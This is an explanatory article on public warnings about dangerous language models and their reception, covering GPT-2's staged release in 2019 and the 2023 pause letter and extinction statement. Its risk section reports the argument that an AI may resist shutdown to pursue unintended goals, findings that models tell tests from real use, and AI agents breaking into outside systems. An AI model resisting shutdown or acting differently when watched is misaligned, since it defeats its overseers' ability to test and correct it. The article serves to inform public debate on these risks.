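# Public warnings that powerful language models are dangerous, and how they have been received

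## What is claimed when a language model is called dangerous, and what sceptics answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Since 2019, when the American company OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2, developers, their employees, outside researchers and public officials have repeatedly warned the public that the newest models are dangerous. Others in the field have answered that the warnings are advertising, a distraction or a bid for favourable laws, that similar warnings have proved unfounded before, or that the models cannot do what the warnings imply. The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

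A language model acquires its abilities through training, rather than from engineers programming them line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes a network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In training, the model makes a prediction, typically of the next word, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network holds representations of grammar, facts and ways of solving problems. For years, developers improved their models mainly by enlarging the network and using more data and computing power. More recently, much of the improvement has come from additional training after that first stage and from letting models work through intermediate steps before answering. The most capable general models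 at any given time are called frontier models. New abilities sometimes appear in them unpredictably, so developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it.

### Three kinds of danger

The word "dangerous" covers three separate claims. One is misuse risk, the risk that people will deliberately use a model to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That score alone does not establish a danger, because defenders can use the same ability, and the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Assessing misuse risk requires evidence of what attackers can do with the model that they could not do without it, along with records of actual attacks. Criminal groups and state-linked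 attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that this could happen. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may pursue a goal that nobody intended. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. If it is also more intelligent than humans, its operators may be unable to correct the mistake. The relevant evidence is how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm and it has no sign that anyone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish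 tests from real use, so reassuring test results are weaker evidence than they were. Its experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, which predates the summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

Ordinary use by millions of people may cause wider social damage, even without criminals or disobedient machines, by eliminating jobs or weakening the habit of checking what one reads. The experts found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Determining how much of any such decline is due to AI will require employment figures gathered over years, with less exposed occupations for comparison.

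Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Misuse could reach this level of severity through an engineered pathogen, and loss of control could reach it through a system that nobody can switch off. There is less evidence for the more severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, finds that crime, false information and failures of critical systems have already caused considerable harm. It says that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic and existential risks remain insufficiently understood.

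The worry about control is much older than language models, and the early examples given here came from people who were not selling chatbots. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really want. Irving John Good, a British statistician, proposed in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could start a cycle in which each version builds a better successor, an idea now known as recursive self-improvement. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, circulated an open letter asking for research to keep AI systems robust and beneficial.

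### Who is speaking

A company that warns about its own model has run tests that few outsiders have seen. It also sells the model and has reasons to withhold important information, so the public tends to receive the company's conclusion with only the evidence it chooses to share.

Employees see some of the same material without having to speak for the firm. But many hold shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet, and their contracts may restrict what they can disclose. Swoboda and colleagues, citing press reports, write that whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements kept staff from alerting the authorities to safety risks. Employees' knowledge is also limited. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* calls Coxon a junior researcher and criticises journalists for hardly asking what his claims were based on.

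Outside researchers have no product to protect, but they depend on what the companies let them examine, and all of them, sceptics included, have careers and readerships of their own. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects in the same article that news coverage treats people from the industry as the experts and puts critics in a "sceptics box".

Officials may know things that the public cannot check. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, said in December 2026 that privately disclosed advances in AI posed "a significant threat" to information security, according to TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*. But officials can expect blame if they keep silent about a real threat, which gives them a motive to speak early on thin evidence.

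### Publicity and criti-hype

Sceptics who make the publicity objection argue that warnings of danger help AI companies attract investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues roughly that AI firms need vast sums from investors for a business that has yet to prove itself, and that investors pay for power. On this account, nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe out humanity, so the warning helps to sell the product, "intentional or not". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour reads the warnings as a claim by insiders that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

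Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings of danger caused the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT's success explains both the funding and the worry, and that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco, have usually played down the danger. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology, and that experts outside the companies are just as worried. The best-known outsiders it cites are the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, though Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023.

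These replies weaken the claim that executives feign alarm. They do much less to weaken Serazio's claim, because he grants that the risk can be real and says only that the warning also serves as marketing. But a sceptic who falls back on his claim no longer has a reason to think the warning false.

Much of this criticism uses the term "criti-hype", from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech. He introduced it in 2021 for criticism that, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) paraphrases him, "both needs and feeds on hype". He meant critics who accept exaggerated claims about a technology's power in order to condemn it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of the US senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. In doing so, he endorsed the makers' claim that the software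 can read emotions, and a ban on that one use would have left job applicants and criminal suspects exposed to a product that may not work.

By 2026 the meaning of "criti-hype" had shifted. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a column on the website of the campaign Pull The Plug, uses it for companies that criticise themselves to promote themselves. The change matters because Vinsel's charge depends on the claims being exaggerated. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses the philosopher Placani's definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". By this definition, a company that accurately describes an alarming ability is not hyping it, even if it profits from the description. Whether a given warning is criti-hype therefore depends on the facts about the model.

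### Distraction

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction objection as a formal argument. Its opening premise lists four effects of talk about existential risk:

- hype and investment grow;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves;
- companies steer discussion towards future risks;
- politicians write laws for systems that do not yet exist.

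The other premise is that, if these effects occur, the talk draws attention away from harm AI does today. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in Prospect that regulators who build rules "around a future fantasy" lose sight of where power lies now.

The philosophers find both premises poorly supported. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the objection predicts. Attention need not be fixed either, since alarm about one risk can raise interest in others. They do concede some trade-offs. A regulator who cares most about present bias may put effort into cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their verdict calls for some caution because one of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which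 has campaigned on existential risk for years. Their evidence also ends in 2024, so it cannot show whether the much louder warnings of 2026 have drawn attention away from other problems.

### Regulatory capture

Some sceptics object that a leading firm's warnings protect its own position. The danger it describes justifies licences, tests or outright bans, and a rich firm can bear those burdens or help to draft them, while a small rival cannot. Astral Codex Ten considers this the most popular of the cynical explanations and responds that Sam Altman was giving such warnings before he had started OpenAI. In February 2015, ten months before he did so, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate it. Any particular rule he supports today could still be unfair to OpenAI's competitors, depending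 on what the rule says.

Another version of the objection attributes the opposite motive to companies. Sparkes, in *هل يخرج الذكاء الاصطناعي حقاً عن السيطرة؟* (Arabic for "Is AI really getting out of control?"), reports that Mhairi Aitken, formerly of the Alan Turing Institute in London, thinks companies talk about slowing down to look responsible and persuade legislators to leave them alone. A company could want weak rules in one place and rules that keep out competitors in another. But a critic who counts both support for regulation and resistance to it as proof of self-interest is no longer testing the claim against evidence.

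### False alarms

Jones sees no reason to believe the next warning, because technology executives have already announced mass unemployment, imminent and unimaginable risks and loss of control, and "none of that has come to pass". This assumes that the earlier warnings resemble the new one closely enough for their failure to count against it. His list weakens that assumption by including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would vanish within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars, which were boasts by other people about other subjects. Some of the warnings he mocks gave no date, so they cannot yet have failed. How much earlier warnings should lower belief in the next one depends on what each predicted and by when.

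### Doubt that the capability exists

The remaining objection is that the harm would require an ability nobody has shown the models to have. Aitken told Sparkes that there is no concrete evidence of superintelligence or of models repeatedly improving themselves. When AI agents broke into outside computers, she said, they did so in tests designed to measure that skill, and the companies had failed to put proper safeguards around them. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey doubts that present systems have real intelligence, but he thinks there is a genuine, limited risk worth planning for. Prospect also objects to "artificial general intelligence" as a measure, arguing that the term groups together whichever abilities are measurable and commercially useful.

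The lack of public evidence supports this objection less than it seems to, because developers keep so much of the evidence private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the warnings in finding that tests can miss dangerous abilities when a model recognises that it is being tested, but it also supports the sceptics in finding that good test scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice. Aitken's point about self-improvement is also compatible with a more modest claim, that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors under human direction.

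The dispute is often about the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Opponents disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who rejects the alarm, expects countermeasures to keep pace, with personal AI assistants filtering out manipulation as spam filters stop junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century, with no second chance after a failure. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but the finding suggests that demonstrating what today's model can do will leave many such disagreements unresolved.

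### Where the objections collide

A sceptic would struggle to hold all five objections at once, because the claim that the models barely work is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are already destroying livelihoods. Blix and Glimmer oppose the AI industry, but in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* they call the habit of dismissing everything as hype "dangerously inadequate". They cite visas revoked on the basis of AI tools and a jobs crisis that they believe is under way.

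Whether a language model can be both weak and dangerous depends partly on what "weak" means. Faulty software can do serious damage if an employer or a border agency trusts it, as the emotion recognition case suggests, so a critic can deny that a model is intelligent and still call it harmful. Calling a model weak does conflict with calling it dangerous when the harm depends on the model doing its job well. A program that cannot write competent copy will not displace copywriters for long, and one that cannot find software flaws is no use to a hacker.

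### Costly signals

Some researchers judge whether a speaker is sincere by looking at what the speaker stands to lose. A costly signal is a statement or act that is more believable because an insincere speaker would stand to lose a lot by it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applies the idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of signal. A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. Sunk costs are incurred at the outset, as with a testing laboratory. Installment costs are incurred later and continue over time, as with ongoing outside verification. Reducible costs are incurred immediately but can be earned back, as when a firm invests in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

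People who warn of extinction in an interview give up little by doing so. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales, although the attention may make up for some of the loss. Someone who resigns can give up a great deal. Astral Codex Ten reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, putting $2 million in shares at risk.

Cost is still an imperfect guide to sincerity. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial firms may calculate costs differently from governments, so outsiders may misjudge them. The potential gain also matters. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The difficulty is that an aggressive state might make a show of restraint despite the cost, and wait,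 if the eventual gain were large enough. The same reasoning applies to companies. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both have trillion-dollar stock market listings in view, and an insincere firm could afford to lose a few weeks of sales for that much money. The calculation is different for an employee who gives up his shares. It is hard to see Kokotajlo's warnings as advertising for OpenAI, though he may still be wrong to put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

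## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019

The public warnings began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a text generator called GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it on some 8 million web pages, and its 1.5 billion parameters made it more than ten times the size of its predecessor. GPT-2 could continue a few lines of text in the same style. In one sample, researchers supplied two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model's continuation included a fictional Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz who had found them.

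OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced GPT-2, acknowledged that the model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical subjects. The researchers had chosen the published samples by hand.

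OpenAI's post listed four ways people might abuse a model like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. All four are misuse risks, and the post doesn't mention the risk of people losing control of a model. OpenAI withheld the full model, its dataset and its training code, and published a version with less than a tenth of the parameters.

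### "Too dangerous to share"

In its February announcement, OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications". It called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement did not use the word "dangerous", although the episode is usually summarised that way, as in The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019). OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

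The headline describes OpenAI's decision fairly, since withholding a model for fear of abuse means treating it as too dangerous to publish. But it makes a tentative precaution sound like an established finding. Anyone who cites GPT-2 as a false alarm should specify which claim failed. OpenAI had said that people could use such models for harm and that it wanted time to find out how likely this was, but it had not predicted a wave of fake news by any particular date.

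The fullest account of the decision comes from *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how the AI field shares risky work. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for it between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport around the turn of 2019. He posted the results to colleagues, who became more alarmed. Some people had already told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018.

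Cameron acknowledged that fear of misuse was only part of the reason for withholding GPT-2, and called the decision "a symbolic thing" as well. He expected far more capable models within about five years and thought researchers should start changing their publishing habits early, even if the attempt looked like a joke. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use of a related system, and Cameron concluded that OpenAI should try to frame the subject before others did. OpenAI's staff were therefore seeking attention, though by Cameron's account they wanted it in order to change the field's norms.

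### Four models in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach staged release, which means publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later if no serious harm appears. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sizes in the table below. OpenAI's first posts listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

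| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI made available |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The smallest model, to everyone |
| May | 355 million | The second model to everyone, with a collection of machine-written texts for research on detection; the two larger models to selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | The third model to everyone, with a template contract for sharing models between organisations |
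| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model to everyone, with a program for detecting its output |

OpenAI left time between releases for research. Four universities and institutes studied whether readers believed the model's text, whether extremists could exploit the model, how biased it was and whether software could recognise its writing. OpenAI also watched how people used each model before publishing the next.

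### Precaution or publicity stunt

Researchers immediately disagreed about whether the decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Jack Clark, who headed OpenAI's policy team at the time, mostly remembers the hostility. In *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he writes that people saw "weird marketing for a trinket", an affront to academic norms and to the "Open" in the company's name, or young people making claims about a world they did not understand.

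In this early form, the publicity objection was as much about scientific credit as about money. One critic, whom Shevlane quotes without naming, wrote on a blog that OpenAI seemed to think its technology was special when the work was "straight down the middle" of mainstream language research. Another remarked sarcastically on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word) on a standard collection of Wikipedia text was 0.8 lower than the previous record.

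The critic's figure was right. OpenAI reported a perplexity of 17.48 on that collection, against an earlier best of 18.3. But the same table shows much larger gains on other tests. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6. Neither number measures how well the model's text would deceive a reader, which was what worried OpenAI.

Shevlane thinks the accusation of hype was almost unavoidable. A powerful new ability brings its makers credit and may also create a risk, so a laboratory that announces the risk will seem to be claiming the credit. University researchers already resented how skillfully company laboratories promoted their papers. If this explanation is right, OpenAI would have been accused of hype whatever its motives, so outsiders can learn little about those motives from the accusation.

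The complaint about journalists is harder to dismiss. Reporters had tried GPT-2 before the wider research community could, and some scientists objected on social media that OpenAI had gone to the press before opening a discussion among academics. Going to the press first fits Cameron's account of wanting to frame the subject early, but it also meant that the first public descriptions of the model came from people less able to test the claims. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and gave the smaller versions away under an open licence, but it stood to gain from the attention, and its announcement ended by inviting readers excited about language models to apply for a job.

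OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, responds to the comparison with Photoshop, which had let people fake pictures for years. It argues that fakes had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It also argues that researchers have to consider how what they publish could be misused if progress in AI is to be sustainable.

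*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the website fast.ai the day after the announcement, was more tentative. It sets out a case for releasing the model, on the grounds that this side "hasn't had much thoughtful input yet". It agrees with OpenAI that judging malicious uses takes several kinds of expertise and a knowledge of history, and does not claim to know whether the company should have published.

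### Other people build the model

Staged release could work only while nobody else published an equivalent model, and many groups could build one. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI was among the first. In late May it announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news, along with software for detecting such text. The team withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that not releasing models was the greatest danger, because researchers would have no defence ready when attackers built their own.

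Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, nearly ended the experiment in June. He had spent about 200 hours on a copy of GPT-2, using free computing time from Google, which he valued at around $43,000, and he announced that he would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. Clark spoke to him within a day about Russian disinformation, which made Leahy hesitate but did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with superintelligent AI, then told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but argued that the important thing was for laboratories to get used to taking their time before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy agreed immediately and did not release his model, which later proved much weaker than the original.

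On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, Brown University graduate students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen put their own full-size copy of GPT-2 online. In standard tests it performed slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google. Gokaslan said they wasted most of it on further attempts after the first had given the best result. He thought a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model whose output users could steer more easily.

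From then on, withholding the original model protected the public only from people who could not download a similar one elsewhere. OpenAI's statements differ somewhat on how much this affected its plans. When it published the full model in November, OpenAI wrote that it had continued with its original schedule even though others had released larger models. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models did contribute to the decision.

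OpenAI had expected others to replicate GPT-2 and had claimed only to be delaying them, so the copies did not refute its original argument. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI gained four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded something comparable to the full model, and he calls this a partial success. Several companies cooperated without being convinced that the danger was serious. AI21, an Israeli firm, thought the fears of fake news were overdone but followed OpenAI's timetable out of respect for colleagues. An employee of Hugging Face, which built language software, said the firm had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing first would have been unfair.

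OpenAI may also have encouraged some of the copying. Zellers's group and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own versions after failing to get adequate access. Clark now suspects that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published the model immediately, since fewer people would have wanted to prove it wrong. That is plausible, but immediate publication would also have made the full model available to everyone in February, so withholding it may still have delayed the technology's spread.

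### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people would believe news articles written by GPT-2. In their first experiment, a person picked the better articles, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles.

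The second experiment had no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. Solaiman and colleagues report average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was too small to rule out chance.

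Some readers' comments suggest how the text passed as human writing. One reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others explained away inaccuracies or relied on a general feeling that the events were plausible. Several suspected fake news, but none indicated that a machine had written the story.

These scores show that readers found the text credible, but every story began from the same sentence, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone's political beliefs changed. OpenAI treated the small gain from the third model to the fourth as a reason to publish the fourth. But if a developer always compares a new model with the one it has just released, every step can look small even when the total change is large.

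In a simpler study of extremism, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of writing, one each from right-wing extremists, Marxist-Leninists, jihadists and anarchists. They had each model complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed its last sentence back to it three times and joined the pieces. Each model's output used the vocabulary of its ideology, and a sorting algorithm could largely tell the four apart. There were lapses, such as a right-wing text that called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to hostility to Islam. The experiment showed that extremists with some technical skill could produce propaganda this way, but not that the propaganda would win recruits.

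Software for detecting machine-written text performed well in the laboratory but less well against an opponent who adapted. OpenAI's best detector identified the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. An earlier, simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76% after researchers trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews. OpenAI thought a website would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99% because of the volume of ordinary writing. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would accuse the writers of 50,000 posts in every million.

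OpenAI meanwhile watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or other evidence that anyone was doing it. The people discussing misuse understood little about the technology. The researchers attributed these people's interest to press coverage of OpenAI's original announcement, and it had declined by mid-May.

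"We've seen no strong evidence of misuse so far," OpenAI concluded in November. This finding is reasonably good evidence about amateurs on open forums, but poor evidence about governments and organised criminals, whom OpenAI said it could not monitor well. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The finding is also weak evidence about the full model, because the public had no access to a model of that size until the Brown students published theirs in late August.

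Most of this evidence came from OpenAI or from partners it had chosen. *Release Strategies* lists the Cornell and Middlebury researchers as co-authors with OpenAI staff. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who receives early access to a model, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

### What scientists owe the public

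The dispute over GPT-2 reflected a broader disagreement about the responsibilities of inventors. Shevlane reads staged release as a claim that research can directly harm society, and that scientists should therefore warn the public, monitor how people use their work and adjust when they publish. Many AI researchers rejected some part of this view.

Some regarded a trained model as knowledge, and knowledge as good for society almost by definition. Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory what he would do if he built a model that he believed would harm the world on balance. He replied that he could not think of such a case. Others accepted that harm was possible but thought scientists could not prevent it. A doctoral student in Europe compared AI to nuclear energy and said that researchers provide tools and other people decide how to use them.

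Shevlane also identifies the view that the public is a threat to science and that researchers therefore need to manage how people see AI. OpenAI's announcement was bound to offend anyone who held that view. Another position gives society a say in the decisions themselves. Staged release did this only to a limited degree, because OpenAI controlled both access and timing.

A more practical argument was over who should examine GPT-2. Zellers and others believed that access for researchers should come before almost everything else, because models like Grover could learn to recognise machine-written text. Shevlane asked Zellers whether releasing 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers said that he would not give guns to everyone but would let researchers study them to look for defences. Shevlane objects that studying a weapon does not always reveal a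 defence against it. A member of OpenAI's policy team said that AI researchers had no idea how someone might use a model to topple a government in East Africa, and that the company needed disinformation experts to understand such risks.

Both sides had a point. Technical researchers could measure how easily software recognised GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI's restrictions excluded many who could have helped. But their tests could not show whether a propaganda agency would find the model cheaper or more useful than its human writers, which was a central part of the original warning.

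### Wrong, early or untestable

Five years later, Clark judged that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that appeared far later. He also thought the harm was less significant than the company had expected. He thought the most disruptive use had been people mass-producing low-grade content to try to make money online, whereas OpenAI had been thinking about deliberate malice. Abuse grew once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use, though OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled and well funded as itself.

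Clark had his own reasons for this verdict. By 2024 he was at Anthropic, and he wrote the essay partly to explain why he had become wary of licences for AI development and other strict rules. An early warning that overreached helped his argument. But he was also criticising a decision he had helped to make, and he pointed out that OpenAI had run experiments on fake news but none to support its warning about impersonation.

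Later evidence supports the general direction of the warning, notably the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding on criminal use of AI and the World Internet Conference's finding on false information. Neither finding concerns GPT-2 or separates the effect of machine-written text from that of human lies or fabricated images. They confirm that people misuse GPT-2's successors but don't show how much more deception language models have caused.

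The case for the warning is much weaker if it is applied only to GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone could download the full model from November of that year, yet by Clark's account the feared abuses came mostly with later and better systems. The nine-month delay is unlikely to explain this, because it gave the public no reliable way to recognise machine-written text. Some misuse may have gone unseen, and the absence of harm is always hard to interpret. Still, OpenAI was probably right about the kinds of misuse but wrong to treat them as imminent.

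Part of the warning could not be proven wrong, because OpenAI said only that it could "imagine" certain uses and gave no date or scale. The company could have estimated, for example, how much GPT-2 would reduce the cost of running a thousand fake accounts, and others could have checked that figure. Without such an estimate, supporters can point to the abuses that eventually came, and critics can point to the quiet months after November 2019. Both sides did so again when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

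A longer delay would have failed anyway because the technology was getting cheaper. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and puts the figure for 2024 at around $250. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) gives a lower figure, about $20 for a model of the same class.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release. It also records a case in which the method failed. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. By then OpenAI had changed its own approach. It let people use GPT-2's much larger successor, GPT-3, through an online interface without giving them a copy of the model.

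## The pause letter and the extinction statement, 2023

By March 2023 the debate had moved from whether OpenAI should publish a model it had already built, as in 2019, to whether anyone should build the next one. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every developer to stop training anything more powerful for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, signed the statement.

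### What each text asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately and in a way that outsiders could verify, though most AI research could continue. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety rules to ensure that new systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked governments for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

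Some of the letter's reasons for the pause concerned models much like those already on sale. It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and whether employers should automate every job. It also asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. The letter quoted a recent OpenAI statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had arrived.

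Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the total computation used in training, so that a pause could apply above a fixed threshold. Inspectors could check computation more easily than intelligence. But developers can also improve a model by letting it work for longer before it answers, and a limit on training computation would not cover that.

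The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". It does not call for a halt, set a deadline or propose a policy. A short preamble explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

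### Who signed, and who waited for May

More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders initially signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Later totals are less certain. Two students who studied the signatories put the number above 50,000 within two months, but the Future of Life Institute was showing 31,810 in August 2026. Some early signatures were forged, including those of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute said the letter had spread on social media before its planned release, and it then tightened its checks.

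Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories to the May statement on the day it appeared. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton (who had just left Google) also signed, along with several Chinese professors, a US congressman and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted online the same day, noted that no one from Meta had signed.

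The company heads' choice is easiest to explain by what each signature would have committed them to. An executive who signed the letter would have publicly called on his own company to halt its most important work, and would have looked foolish if it carried on. In CSET's terms, he would have tied his hands. An executive who signed the May statement could start training a larger model immediately without contradicting himself.

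Competition made it harder for companies to pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed the letter, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to observe it. The Future of Life Institute believed the laboratories would like to pause but feared falling behind, and argued that a joint public commitment would remove that pressure.

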